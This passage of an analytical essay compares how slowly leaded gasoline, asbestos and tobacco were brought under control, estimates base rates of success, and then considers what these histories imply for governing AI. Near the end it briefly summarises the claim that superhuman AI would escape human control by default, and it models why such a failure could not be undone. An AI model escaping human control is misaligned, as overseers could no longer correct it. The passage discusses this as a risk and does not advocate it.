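The timeliness rule can classify a hazard as a failure, but the result may depend on a small detail. The United States cut lead to a tenth of a gram per gallon in 1986, 21 years after Patterson's article, so it misses a 20-year deadline by one year but would meet a 25-year one. Germany had cut the lead in its gasoline by three-quarters by 1976, but its limit was still more than five times the American limit of 1986, so whether Germany passes depends on how large a cut counts as control.

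The harm rule sets no natural threshold for success, but it can show damage that the length of a delay does not. The Americans who lost the most IQ points to lead were born between 1966 and 1970, just after Patterson's article, because cars were then burning so much leaded gasoline. Judged by length alone, the 21-year delay sounds moderate for a change to a whole country's fuel.

### How the lag changes with the dates

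The next table shows how many years passed from several starting points to the first rule, to effective control and to a ban. Each figure is the difference between two calendar years, so it may be off by one.

| Hazard and country | Counted from | To first rule | To effective control | To ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, United States | Early warning, 1922 | 51 (1973) | 64 (1986) | 74 (1996) |
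| | Washington conference, 1925 | 48 | 61 | 71 |
| | Official recognition of hidden harm, 1977 | Rule came 4 years earlier | 9 | 19 |
| | First strong study of children, 1979 | Rule came 6 years earlier | 7 | 17 |
| Asbestos, Britain | Early warning, 1898 | 33 (1931) | 87 (1985) | 101 (1999) |
| | First strong study of lung scarring, 1930 | 1 | 55 | 69 |
| | First strong study of lung cancer, 1955 | Rule came 24 years earlier | 30 | 44 |
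| | Expert consensus on mesothelioma, 1964 | Rule came 33 years earlier | 21 | 35 |
| Cigarettes, Britain | Early warning, 1939 | 26 (1965) | 68 (2007) | No ban |
| | First strong study, 1950 | 15 | 57 | No ban |
| | Royal College report, 1962 | 3 | 45 | No ban |

The date of "effective control" is debatable for asbestos and cigarettes. Britain tightened its asbestos rules in 1969, but the epidemiologist Julian Peto later calculated that about one worker in ten would still get asbestosis under the new dust limit. The table therefore uses 1985, when Britain banned the two most dangerous types of asbestos. For cigarettes it uses 2007, when England made workplaces smoke-free and the smoking rate had fallen to about half its 1974 level.

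The United States took 71 years to deal with leaded gasoline if we count from the 1925 conference to the 1996 ban, but only 7 if we count from Needleman's tooth study to the 1986 limit. Both figures are correct but misleading. Needleman's study came late partly because the lead industry had paid for nearly all the research until then. If we count from the first strong study, the government looks quick when industry has prevented such studies. Counting from the first warning makes the government look too slow, since a warning nearly always comes before anybody could reasonably be sure.

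The end date also matters, because the 1996 ban ended very little exposure. By 1995 leaded fuel made up only 0.6 percent of American gasoline sales, according to EPA (1996), and contained less than 2,000 tons of lead, compared with about 200,000 tons in 1973.

The date of the first rule is usually too early to count as the date a harm was managed. EPA (1973) announced limits on lead in gasoline that would not begin until July 1975, and the companies then fought them in court. In Britain, inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 asbestos rules in the next 37 years, according to the European Environment Agency's history of asbestos.

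The fairest single measure is probably the time from adequate evidence to effective control. That was 21 years for leaded gasoline in the United States, 55 years for asbestos in Britain, and 43 years for cigarettes in Britain.

### Judging the warnings without hindsight

Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of British factories, wrote in a book published in 1934 that opportunities to prevent asbestos disease had been "badly missed". He admitted that he was looking back "in the light of present knowledge". We also have hindsight, which makes it easy to overrate a warning that proved right. It is fairer to ask what a sensible official could have justified with the evidence of the time, given what acting would have cost.

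William Mansfield Clark had no measurements when he warned about leaded gasoline in 1922. But lead was well known to be poisonous, and Benjamin Franklin had complained in the eighteenth century about how slowly people acted on that knowledge. The fuel was not yet on sale, so delaying it a year for experiments would have done little harm. Clark's letter justified that delay, though not a permanent ban.

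The official committee of 1926 wrote that if leaded gasoline became widespread, conditions might be "very different from those studied by us". That was a good reason to keep measuring and looking for a substitute, but too little of this was done. One member, Winslow, recommended a continued search for alternatives, but according to Needleman and Gee the final report left this out.

Lucy Deane's 1898 warning about asbestos justified a survey of workers and better ventilation, but not a ban. She wrote that the only convincing proof would be reliable statistics on deaths, which she had neither the time nor the means to collect. When Montague Murray's patient said that his nine workmates had all died, nobody checked. The same year Murray told the government about this patient, a French inspector reported roughly 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work and described equipment to capture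 the dust.

British factory officials looked into asbestos again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to act. Yet by 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, based on what was known at the time. Their decision was easier than a government's, because they risked losing only some customers if they were wrong, rather than closing a factory by mistake.

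The cancers were harder to foresee. In the preface to its first volume of case histories, the European Environment Agency says that people "were taken by surprise" by mesothelioma. That seems fair, since no official in 1930 could have predicted it. But lung scarring was already a good reason to control dust before anyone understood the whole danger, and controls strict enough to prevent the scarring would also have prevented many of the cancers.

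Franz Hermann Müller's 1939 smoking study looks more decisive in hindsight than it should have at the time, because it was small and relied on the memories of grieving relatives. It justified a larger study and perhaps a caution to smokers. A medical student's suspicion of tobacco dust in 1898 was little more than a guess, so it justified less.

### The case for calling them successes

The best argument for counting "eventually managed" as success is that the harm stopped growing and then fell a long way. Lead emissions from road vehicles in Europe fell from 119,000 tonnes in 1975 to 19,500 in 1995, although traffic increased. The share of American children aged one to five with at least 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood fell from 77.8 percent in the late 1970s to 4.4 percent by the early 1990s.

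Regulators expected large gains from the final cuts. *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985) describes the new American limit, and the magazine issue it appeared in estimated that the limit would spare 172,000 children harm in 1986 alone. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. UNEP led the campaign and has an interest in reporting a large number, but the benefit was certainly large.

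This decline was not inevitable. German researchers modeled their country without any limits on lead in gasoline and found that average blood lead levels would have risen well past the point health officials considered dangerous.

Institutions also learned. In 1925 the surgeon general had no power to ban leaded gasoline, but by 1976 a federal court had accepted that the EPA could act before anyone had proved harm. The agency also corrected its own forecast. In 1982 it predicted that refiners would use 21.4 billion grams of lead in 1988. It later raised that figure to 35.7 billion, partly because drivers were putting leaded fuel into 16 percent of the cars that needed unleaded (EPA, 1985). The EPA then cut the limit on lead in gasoline by about 90 percent.

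But institutions can lose what they have learned. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* warns that the September 2026 ruling against the EPA's methylene chloride rule could disrupt chemical regulation as much as the 1991 asbestos ruling did, even though Congress rewrote the law in 2016. After an outcry, the EPA dropped its 2025 plan to rewrite the chrysotile asbestos ban, according to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*.

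Optimists can add that societies grew richer and healthier throughout. American life expectancy rose from about 59 years in 1925 to about 76 in 1996, and refiners sold leaded gasoline for nearly that whole period. This is good evidence that slow control need not ruin a country, but it doesn't show that control was fast enough. Vaccines, antibiotics and clean water would have lengthened lives even without leaded gasoline or cigarettes, and people would have lived longer still if fewer of them had smoked.

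### The case against

Controlling a hazard later does nothing for the people it has already killed. Some families receive money, but often not much. Until campaigners exposed the practice, the British company Turner Brothers paid some asbestos widows about a pound a week, under arrangements that had hardly changed since the 1930s. In 2000, by contrast, the family of a London surgeon received £1.15 million after he died of mesothelioma at 47. He had breathed dust from damaged pipe insulation in tunnels under the hospital where he trained. A person who lost four IQ points to car exhaust as a child cannot show that it happened.

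Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do so. By that standard, leaded gasoline could still have been worthwhile overall. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be poisoned for other people's benefit will disagree, and better estimates of the gains and losses will not settle that disagreement.

Much of the harm was also avoidable. Banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared most of the victims, according to the Dutch estimate. Asbestos would count as "eventually managed" with either date.

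A country's verdict that a hazard turned out all right is also suspect because only the living can give it. Deane noticed in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers, "the survivors of their mates", who seem to thrive on it. David Gee, who later co-wrote the European Environment Agency's asbestos history, visited British asbestos plants as a union adviser in the 1980s, and workers there pointed to the healthy retired colleagues who came to the annual party. He and Morris Greenberg call this reasoning the "pensioners' party fallacy", because the workers who could have proved the harm were too ill to attend or were dead.

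### What the products gave beyond their substitutes

A defender can grant all this harm and argue that the products still did more good than damage. Leaded gasoline saved fuel, asbestos stopped fires and many smokers enjoy smoking. But a product deserves credit only for what it gave beyond the best available substitute:

net benefit = (product's benefit − product's harm) − (substitute's benefit − substitute's harm)

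Suppose an insulating material brings benefits worth 100 and does harm worth 30, while a substitute brings benefits worth 95 and does harm worth 5. Using the first material leaves society 20 worse off than using the substitute, even though it has a surplus of 70, because the substitute's surplus is 90.

The main alternative to leaded gasoline was alcohol. Shortly before the 1925 conference, the US Department of Commerce printed but did not release a report on other antiknock fuels, mostly alcohol blends, which drivers in about two dozen industrial countries were already using. Cars therefore did not need lead, though Midgley's estimate of two dollars a gallon for alcohol suggests that lead was much cheaper. Needleman and Gee argue that a ten-year phase-out begun any time after 1925 would have pushed companies to develop safer additives and better engines. That is speculative, but by 1985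 the economic case was clearly against lead. The EPA expected its new limit to save about $6 billion by 1992 in car maintenance, pollution and medical costs, before subtracting what refiners would spend.

Lead was more valuable in aircraft. A German memo from the Second World War described modern warfare as impossible without tetraethyl lead, which American companies had taught the Germans to make. Allied planes also depended on it, so both sides benefited.

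Substitutes need the same scrutiny, because a critic who assumes they were all harmless oversimplifies the calculation. In 1919 London buses ran well on alcohol mixed with benzene, but benzene later proved to cause cancer. MTBE, which many refiners used to replace lead, polluted groundwater.

The answer for asbestos depends on the use. It was probably worth using around some ship boilers in 1930, but was much harder to defend in roofing or ordinary pipe insulation by the 1970s. Asbestos companies had also formed cartels that slowed the spread of substitutes, so asbestos had few rivals partly because of the companies' own actions. American plants used only about 50 tons of asbestos in 2025, all of it to make chlorine, and Flanagan lists membrane cells as an alternative even for that.

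Companies could also have used asbestos with proper dust control. A former director of Johns-Manville later wrote that research, warnings and a rigorous effort to reduce dust could have saved lives, and probably the company's shareholders and the product too.

The defence is weakest for cigarettes. Part of what smokers enjoy is relief from a craving that earlier cigarettes created, and about half of British smokers intend to quit. Tobacco taxes add little to the defence, because they move money from smokers to the government, which could tax something else. Still, some smokers know the risk and prefer to smoke, so a fair calculation has to give their enjoyment some weight.

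### Which rule to use

The right rule depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether people will ever control a new hazard can use the end-state rule, and by that rule these histories are moderately encouraging. A worker who will breathe the dust next year needs to know whether control will come in time, so the lag is more useful. A government deciding whether to allow a product now also needs to know how much harm the product may do before it is controlled. When Gates wrote in 2023 that people had managed such risks before, he answered only the first question.

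## How the base rate changes when the slow cases are counted

An optimist who says that people will *probably* control a new danger is relying on a base rate, the share of comparable past dangers that people controlled. Adding leaded gasoline, asbestos and tobacco to the usual examples can raise or lower that share, depending on how one scores them. The calculations here are illustrations based on assumptions and debatable dates. They are useful for showing which choices matter, but their results are not reliable estimates.

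### How selective citation inflates the record

Suppose people handled half of all past hazards well. A writer cites each well-handled hazard with probability 0.8 and each badly handled one with probability 0.2, perhaps only because the good stories are easier to remember. Out of 100 hazards, she will cite about 40 of the 50 good cases and 10 of the 50 bad ones. About 80 percent of the cases her readers see will be successes, although the true rate is 50 percent.

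In general, if *p* is the true share of successes, *a* the chance that she cites a success and *b* the chance that she cites a failure, then:

share of successes among cited cases = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The distortion depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*. A writer who cites 8 percent of successes and 2 percent of failures misleads readers as much as one who cites 80 and 20 percent. If *a* equals *b*, a short list is as fair on average as a long one. A pessimist who cited failures four times as readily as successes would make the same history look only 20 percent successful.

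A reader who knew the ratio could undo the distortion by multiplying the odds of success in the cited list by *b* ÷ *a*. Here 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, and a quarter of that is 1 to 1, or 50 percent. But this correction doesn't work when the list contains no failures, which is how optimists usually present it, because the odds are then infinite. The reader can only calculate how likely such a list would be. If people handled half of all hazards well, a writer who picked five cases fairly would find five successes only about 3 percent of the time. The writer with the 0.8 and 0.2 habit would do so 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and one who never mentions failures would do so every time.

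A selective list therefore reduces five successes in a row from strong evidence to weak evidence. Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for people who write about technology, so the formula shows only how large the error could be.

### Adding three cases to five

We can take five celebrated successes as given: car safety, aviation safety, the protection of the ozone layer, Y2K and recombinant DNA. Y2K was a flaw that made many computers read the year 2000 as 1900, and programmers fixed it in time. Recombinant DNA work splices genes from one organism into another, and biologists paused it in 1974 until they had agreed on safety rules.

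Five successes in five cases is 100 percent, but nobody should conclude from five cases that failure is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a more cautious estimate in the eighteenth century:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Laplace started by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each case then makes some rates more plausible and others less. After *s* successes in *n* cases, each rate *r* has a weight proportional to *r*ˢ(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the weighted average of all the rates is his formula. In effect, the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

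| How the cases are scored | Successes | Cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five celebrated successes alone | 5 | 5 | 0.86 |
| All three slow cases added as eventual successes | 8 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Leaded gasoline added as a success, asbestos and tobacco as failures | 6 | 8 | 0.70 |
| All three added as failures of timeliness | 5 | 8 | 0.60 |
| The same, with car crashes also a failure | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |

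Including the three hazards can therefore raise the estimate from 0.86 to 0.90, which helps the optimist's case. That scoring is generous, and the end-state rule supports a figure closer to the 0.70 in the third row.

The 0.60 estimate favors the optimist because it counts how long control took in only the three slow cases, not in the other five. Herbert Hoover, then the US secretary of commerce, called a national conference on road deaths in 1924, but the first set of federal safety standards for new cars took effect only in 1968. That delay of 44 years is longer than Britain took to control cigarettes after 1964. If a 20-year deadline applies to every case, car crashes fail too, and the estimate falls to 0.50.

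Leaving cases out inflates the base rate only if the missing cases went worse than those on the list. Omitting cases at random would make the list shorter but not biased. Whether leaded gasoline, asbestos and tobacco went worse depends on whether they are judged by how they ended or by how long they took.

### Weighting by deaths

Counting Y2K, which hurt hardly anyone, as heavily as tobacco may seem absurd. One remedy is to weight each hazard by the number of people it kills. Smoking kills about 7.2 million people a year, road crashes about 1.2 million and asbestos at work about 0.2 million. Nobody has a good yearly toll for leaded gasoline at its peak, but the United Nations Environment Programme estimates that its removal prevents 1.2 million deaths a year, and that figure can be used instead. The other four cases are too small to affect the result.

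Smoking then accounts for 73 percent of the 9.8 million total. If the celebrated cases count as successes and the slow ones as failures, the weighted success rate is 1.2 ÷ 9.8, or 12 percent. If tobacco alone moves to the success column, the rate becomes 86 percent. The rate therefore depends mostly on how tobacco is classified, and the other seven cases barely affect it.

Weighting hazards by deaths also undercounts successes, because a hazard that people stop early kills few people and so gets little weight. One example is the treaty that limited ozone-destroying chemicals. Slides from the European Environment Agency cite an estimate that action since 1987 will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Weighting by deaths that occurred leaves out all of these cases, and weighting by deaths prevented would still miss most of them, because cataracts and most skin cancers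 are not fatal.

Weighting by harm is still useful for estimating how much damage to expect. In a hypothetical set of ten hazards, people control nine quickly, after 1,000 deaths each, and never control the tenth, which kills 10 million. The chance of control is 90 percent, but the average toll is about a million deaths per hazard. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average toll. The 90 percent rate is the right measure of how often people bring hazards under control, and weighting it by deaths would give a badly misleading figure of less than a tenth of one percent.

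### How long control takes

The next table shows how many years each of the eight cases took, rather than scoring each as a success or a failure. It uses the dates already given for lead, asbestos and cigarettes. The starting points for the others are rougher.

| Hazard | Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974, scientists call for a pause | 1976, US research guidelines | 2 |
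| Y2K | 1993, a widely read warning | 2000, repairs complete | 7 |
| Aviation | 1918, regular US airmail flights | 1926, US law on licensing pilots and planes | 8 |
| Ozone layer | 1974, first scientific warning | 1987, treaty | 13 |
| Leaded gasoline, United States | 1965 | 1986 | 21 |
| Cigarettes, Britain | 1964 | 2007 | 43 |
| Car crashes, United States | 1924 | 1968 | 44 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1930 | 1985 | 55 |

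Three of the eight hazards (about 38 percent) came under control within 10 years, four (50 percent) within 20, and seven (about 88 percent) within 50. For the five celebrated successes alone, the shares are 60, 80 and 100 percent. Counting the slow cases therefore lowers the 10-year and 20-year forecasts much more than the 50-year forecast.

Some of these dates make the celebrated cases look faster than they were. The aviation law was only a first rule, and flying became safe gradually over many decades. Rich countries did not stop making most of the ozone-destroying chemicals until 1996. Using that date would make the lag 22 years and reduce the share of cases controlled within 20 years to three in eight.

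The table also uses countries that eventually acted. Worldwide, leaded gasoline took 56 years to bring under control, and smoking and asbestos are still not under control after 62 and 96 years. These two should be recorded as "not yet" rather than left out for lack of an end date, since the unfinished cases are usually the slow ones. With both included, five of the eight hazards came under control within 50 years, or 63 percent, compared with five of six, or 83 percent, if they are left out. Road crashes are arguably an unfinished case too, given how many people they still kill.

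It is too early to say whether a case that began recently will come under control within ten years. Leaded aviation fuel is one such case, if it is dated from the American government's finding in October 2023 that its emissions endanger health. Statisticians count such a case for as long as it has run, then remove it without classing it as controlled or uncontrolled. With aviation fuel added to the table as a ninth case, one of the nine comes under control in year 2, leaving eight-ninths uncontrolled. Aviation fuel drops out after year 3, and two of the remaining seven cases come under control by year 10. The share still uncontrolled is then 8/9 × 5/7, or 63 percent, so about 37 percent came under control within ten years. The adjustment hardly matters here, but it would in a list with many recent cases.

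A short lag also doesn't make a case a success. In Japan, doctors officially identified Minamata disease in 1956. The chemical company Chisso had been releasing methylmercury into a bay where people fished, and it stopped using the process responsible in 1968. That 12-year lag is shorter than the one for the ozone layer, but the European Environment Agency counts 2,273 officially recognized patients by 2011, many of them severely disabled.

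Medicines provide a larger set of lags. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of 6 years between the first report of a bad reaction and the first withdrawal, with the middle half of cases between 1 and 15 years. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was 3 years. These lags are much shorter than those for industrial products, probably in part because drug regulators can demand evidence from the seller. But the review covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out the "not yet" cases, which are harmful drugs still on sale. Newer drugs have also had less time to show long delays, which may explain some of the apparent improvement.

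*How safe are new drugs?* starts from a complete list of the 528 new drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, so it avoids the problem of choosing cases because they are famous. Companies or regulators later withdrew 22 of the drugs, or 4.2 percent, nearly all for safety reasons. This figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous drugs that were caught, because some of the other 506 may be dangerous too. No comparable list exists for technologies in general.

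### The slow cases are a selection too

Lead, asbestos and tobacco are among the most notorious failures in public health, so a critic who adds only these three to the list is also choosing cases by their outcome. The best-known collection of slow cases has the same limitation. The European Environment Agency chose the topics for its second volume on advice from the volume's editors, an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of occupational-health scientists co-founded by the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff. They were looking for hazards that offered lessons, and in most of the cases they found, governments had ignored warnings. The collection is good evidence of how delays happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

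The agency recognized the gap. For its first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Their work built on a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected the 88 alleged false alarms mentioned earlier. Many came from critics of regulation. More than a quarter appear in a collection from the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), a group that campaigns against health fears it considers baseless. ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded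 Health Scares of Recent Times* starts with a 1959 alarm about weedkiller on cranberries.

Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had imposed some measure against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the danger did not exist. They relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, then on journal articles.

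| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Secondhand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger risked creating another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

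The 28 real dangers include asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer. The ozone layer is one of the optimists' favorite successes, but another author lists it as an example of needless panic. This mistake is easy to make because a warning looks exaggerated after people prevent the disaster.

The most costly of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Officials thought stockpiling vaccine and waiting would be too slow, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the program stopped that December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was several times as common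 among vaccinated people as among others. The epidemic never came, but the federal government had spent more than $100 million on the program, and it paid another $83 million to people who sued.

In the other three cases, the United States required warning labels on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, held back approval of food irradiation, and had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 to guard against a crop disease that returned in a milder form. Hansen and Tickner argue that in most of these cases officials could hardly have known better at the time.

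### What the 88 cases can support

Four in 88 is less than 5 percent, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The figure depends heavily on their two tests. The claim that the measles vaccine causes autism was false and did damage by frightening parents, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine. Excluding such cases is reasonable in a study of overregulation, but it leaves out some of the clearest examples for someone who wants to know how often warnings are wrong.

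The unsettled group could change the rate more. If all 32 of those dangers turned out not to exist, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, which is 41 percent of all cases. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would bring the share to 53 percent. That figure is too high, since at least one of the 11, a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield, injured many women before its maker stopped selling it. But the evidence on some unsettled cases has since shifted toward the critics' view. For example, a large review for the World Health Organization in 2024 found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

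Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, made a more basic objection to the original article. He welcomed the attempt to count but thought the researchers called many uncertain risks "real" without demonstrated harm. In some cases, he wrote, they treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, or assumed that children had swallowed contaminated soil and took this as evidence that dioxin was a real danger. Researchers using such rules would find few false alarms however many there were. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently but stand by the main result.

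The 88 cases come from people who were arguing that regulators overreact, so even sorting them all correctly would not show how often warnings are false.

Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, started from a less partisan list, compiled by Edward Lawless, who had chosen 45 public controversies over technology from more than 200. Mazur took 31 of the 45, all health warnings that reached the American news between 1948 and 1971, and judged them with about 30 years of hindsight. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 were valid and 13 were not. That makes 42 percent of the warnings false, about nine times the share Hansen and Tickner found. The two results are compatible, because Mazur asked whether each warning was true, while Hansen and Tickner asked whether a government had wrongly acted on it.

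Mazur's sample is also skewed, because it includes only dangers that became news and Lawless had left out most unsafe working conditions. Lucy Deane's 1898 warning about asbestos dust would have been excluded on both grounds. Mazur also found that warnings from ordinary research at recognized scientific institutions were right more often than those from officials or campaigners, and that heavy publicity made no difference to whether a warning was right. Deane was a factory inspector, and William Mansfield Clark, who warned about leaded gasoline, was a government chemist, so a rule that discounted officials' warnings might have discounted theirs.

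False alarms don't directly change the share of *real* dangers that people control, because they involve no danger to control, but they do change the estimate if they are counted as successes. Some biologists came to think the early fears about recombinant DNA were overblown, and some countries that did little about Y2K had little trouble. If both cases were mostly false alarms, they should count as neither successes nor failures. The record on timeliness would then be three successes and three failures, and Laplace's rule would give 0.50 instead of 0.60.

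### Forgotten cases and the car that counts twice

The strongest reason to think 0.60 is too low is that people forget the hazards they stop early. A chemist drops a compound that makes rats ill, or an engineer redesigns a valve before anyone is hurt, and no historian writes about it. Adding ten such successes to the eight cases would raise the estimate to 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80.

But there are also little-known failures. In the late 1960s and 1970s, New England towns laid more than 700 miles of water pipe with a plastic lining made using a solvent called PCE. Nobody discovered until 1976 that PCE was leaching into the drinking water, although scientists already knew a good deal about its hazards, according to the European Environment Agency. One manufacturer was Johns-Manville, the asbestos company. Other harms may still be unknown because nobody has looked for them, as the effect of exhaust lead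 on children was for decades. Ten forgotten failures would lower the estimate to 6 ÷ 20, or 0.30. Early successes may well outnumber hidden failures, since companies test and discard products all the time, but it is debatable whether a compound that never left the laboratory belongs in the same reference class as gasoline.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one case. The list of eight treats car crashes and leaded gasoline as separate hazards with different outcomes, but one could equally count the car as a single technology. If it counts as a success, because people kept cars and made them much safer, the record is five successes in seven cases and the estimate is 0.67. If it counts as a failure, because removing lead from gasoline took too long, the record is four successes in seven and the estimate is 0.56.

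A critic could go the other way and split asbestos into factories, building sites and old ceilings, and tobacco into smoking and secondhand smoke. That makes five successes in eleven cases, or 0.46. An optimist could reply by splitting aviation into midair collisions, metal fatigue and ice on the wings. With the original three slow cases, that makes seven successes in ten, or 0.67. Researchers face this problem too. Hansen and Tickner list secondhand smoke three times, for lung cancer, breast cancer and hearing loss, and reach three different verdicts. The best protection is to choose a rule for dividing cases before looking at the outcomes, for example by counting each substance or machine once. It is too late to do that with these eight cases because everyone already knows how they turned out.

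Laplace's rule also requires the cases to be independent, and these eight are not, so they contain less information than eight independent cases would. Thomas Midgley, who found the lead additive, later led the team that developed the first of the ozone-depleting refrigerants. Lawyers who sued the asbestos makers used what they had learned against the cigarette companies.

Eight cases would be very few even if they were fully independent. Under Laplace's assumptions, the 95 percent range for the true rate is about 54 to nearly 100 percent after five successes in five cases, and 30 to 86 percent after five successes in eight. The two ranges overlap for more than half of their width, so chance could easily produce the drop in the estimate from 0.86 to 0.60. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 90 independent cases, chosen without regard to how they ended.

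## What the three cases can and cannot show about AI

We can learn about AI from leaded gasoline, asbestos and tobacco only if AI resembles them in the ways that matter. Step 3 of the optimist's argument likewise depends on AI resembling the celebrated successes in the ways that matter. Anyone who rejects the comparison between AI and refrigerants has to explain why AI is more like a fuel additive or a cigarette.

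### How writers on AI use lead and tobacco

Scholars who want a precedent for AI often choose nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Hatz argues that comparing very different technologies can still warn people which policies are likely to fail, in response to critics who object that a bomb has little in common with software. Writers on AI mostly use leaded gasoline and tobacco as warnings of this kind.

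Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, open a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with a parable about Thomas Midgley, who discovered the lead additive. They focus more on self-deception than on delay. Many readers ask why anybody would build a machine that might kill its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book, that inventors have often harmed themselves through recklessness or delusion. Midgley, for example, gave himself lead poisoning with a product he insisted was safe.

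Their other example from these histories is Ronald Fisher, who smoked, disputed that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and died of colon cancer. According to the supplement, long-term smokers get colon cancer 39 percent more often than nonsmokers. The formula used earlier for lead deaths puts the chance that smoking caused his cancer at about 28 percent (0.39 ÷ 1.39). Smoking may well not have caused Fisher's death, but he did risk his own health on his opinion.

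Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, quotes the book's claim that people have often ignored catastrophic risks, "from leaded petrol to Chornobyl". He replies that many predictions of catastrophe were wrong, including Yudkowsky's own warning that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. This is a fair objection to arguing from a few famous warnings that came true, but he also says that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

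In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to help California decide how to govern AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) used tobacco as one of their case studies. They stress that the cigarette companies had evidence of harm while they paid for public statements that the harm was uncertain. The companies also fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack.

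Bommasani and colleagues conclude that AI companies, which know the most about their own systems, should share what they find, and that outsiders should check it. They call transparency "necessary but insufficient". The history of smoking is especially good evidence that it is insufficient. Doll and Hill published their evidence in 1950, but Britain did not bring smoking under effective control until 2007. Bommasani and colleagues also say that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco companies.

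Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, compares AI with three chemical products in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024). Some AI may be a weapon from the start, like mustard gas; some may be a useful tool that people also turn into a weapon, like dynamite; and some may be a useful product that does unintended harm, like leaded gasoline. His examples of unintended harm include a hiring program at Amazon that learned to prefer men, and an imagined AI companion that draws lonely people further from others.

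The AI companion resembles lead more closely than Amazon's program does. Amazon could find the bias by counting whom the program favored, but a company that sells AI companions has no particular reason to track how many friends its customers have. Miller thinks General Motors preferred lead to alcohol because it could not patent alcohol. Similarly, the most profitable companion may be one that people find hard to leave.

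Miller advises people to listen to critics before a product becomes widespread. This would have worked in 1925, but critics are often wrong, so the rule is too simple. Miller is not a pessimist. He calls the long list of dangerous inventions good news because it offers many precedents for managing them. In *Book Review* (2025), he complained that the cause of AI safety deserved a better book than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

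### Failures that nobody can undo

Leaded gasoline harmed millions of children, but courts, laboratories and governments were still able to end its use. They might not be able to do the same with AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default. If they are right, people would have no second chance, and it would be no comfort that earlier societies eventually corrected their mistakes.

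A small calculation shows why delay matters more for this kind of danger. Suppose that people will control a hazard after *n* years, unless a disaster first makes control impossible, and that the chance of such a disaster is 1 percent a year. The chance of reaching control is then:

0.99ⁿ

The chance is 81 percent if control takes 21 years, as it did for leaded gasoline in the United States, and 58 percent if it takes 55 years, as it did for asbestos in Britain. For lead and asbestos, the yearly chance of such a disaster was practically zero, so a longer delay meant more victims but did not make control less likely.

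The 1 percent figure is only an assumption, and we can't get a better estimate from history, because every technology in the historical record left historians alive to write about it. This survivorship bias doesn't make a technology that kills everyone likely, but it makes a long record of survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

One reply is that the objection assumes AI can fail so badly, which is in dispute. Another is that people act faster when a danger is obvious. In Miller's account, mustard gas badly injured a chemist in Berlin in 1913, armies used it in 1917, and governments agreed to prohibit chemical weapons in 1925. The twelve years between that injury and the agreement were short compared with the delays over lead and asbestos. But the agreement came only after the gas had injured large numbers of soldiers, and a ban that follows the first disaster is useless if nobody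 can recover from that disaster. Italy also used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, after the agreement.

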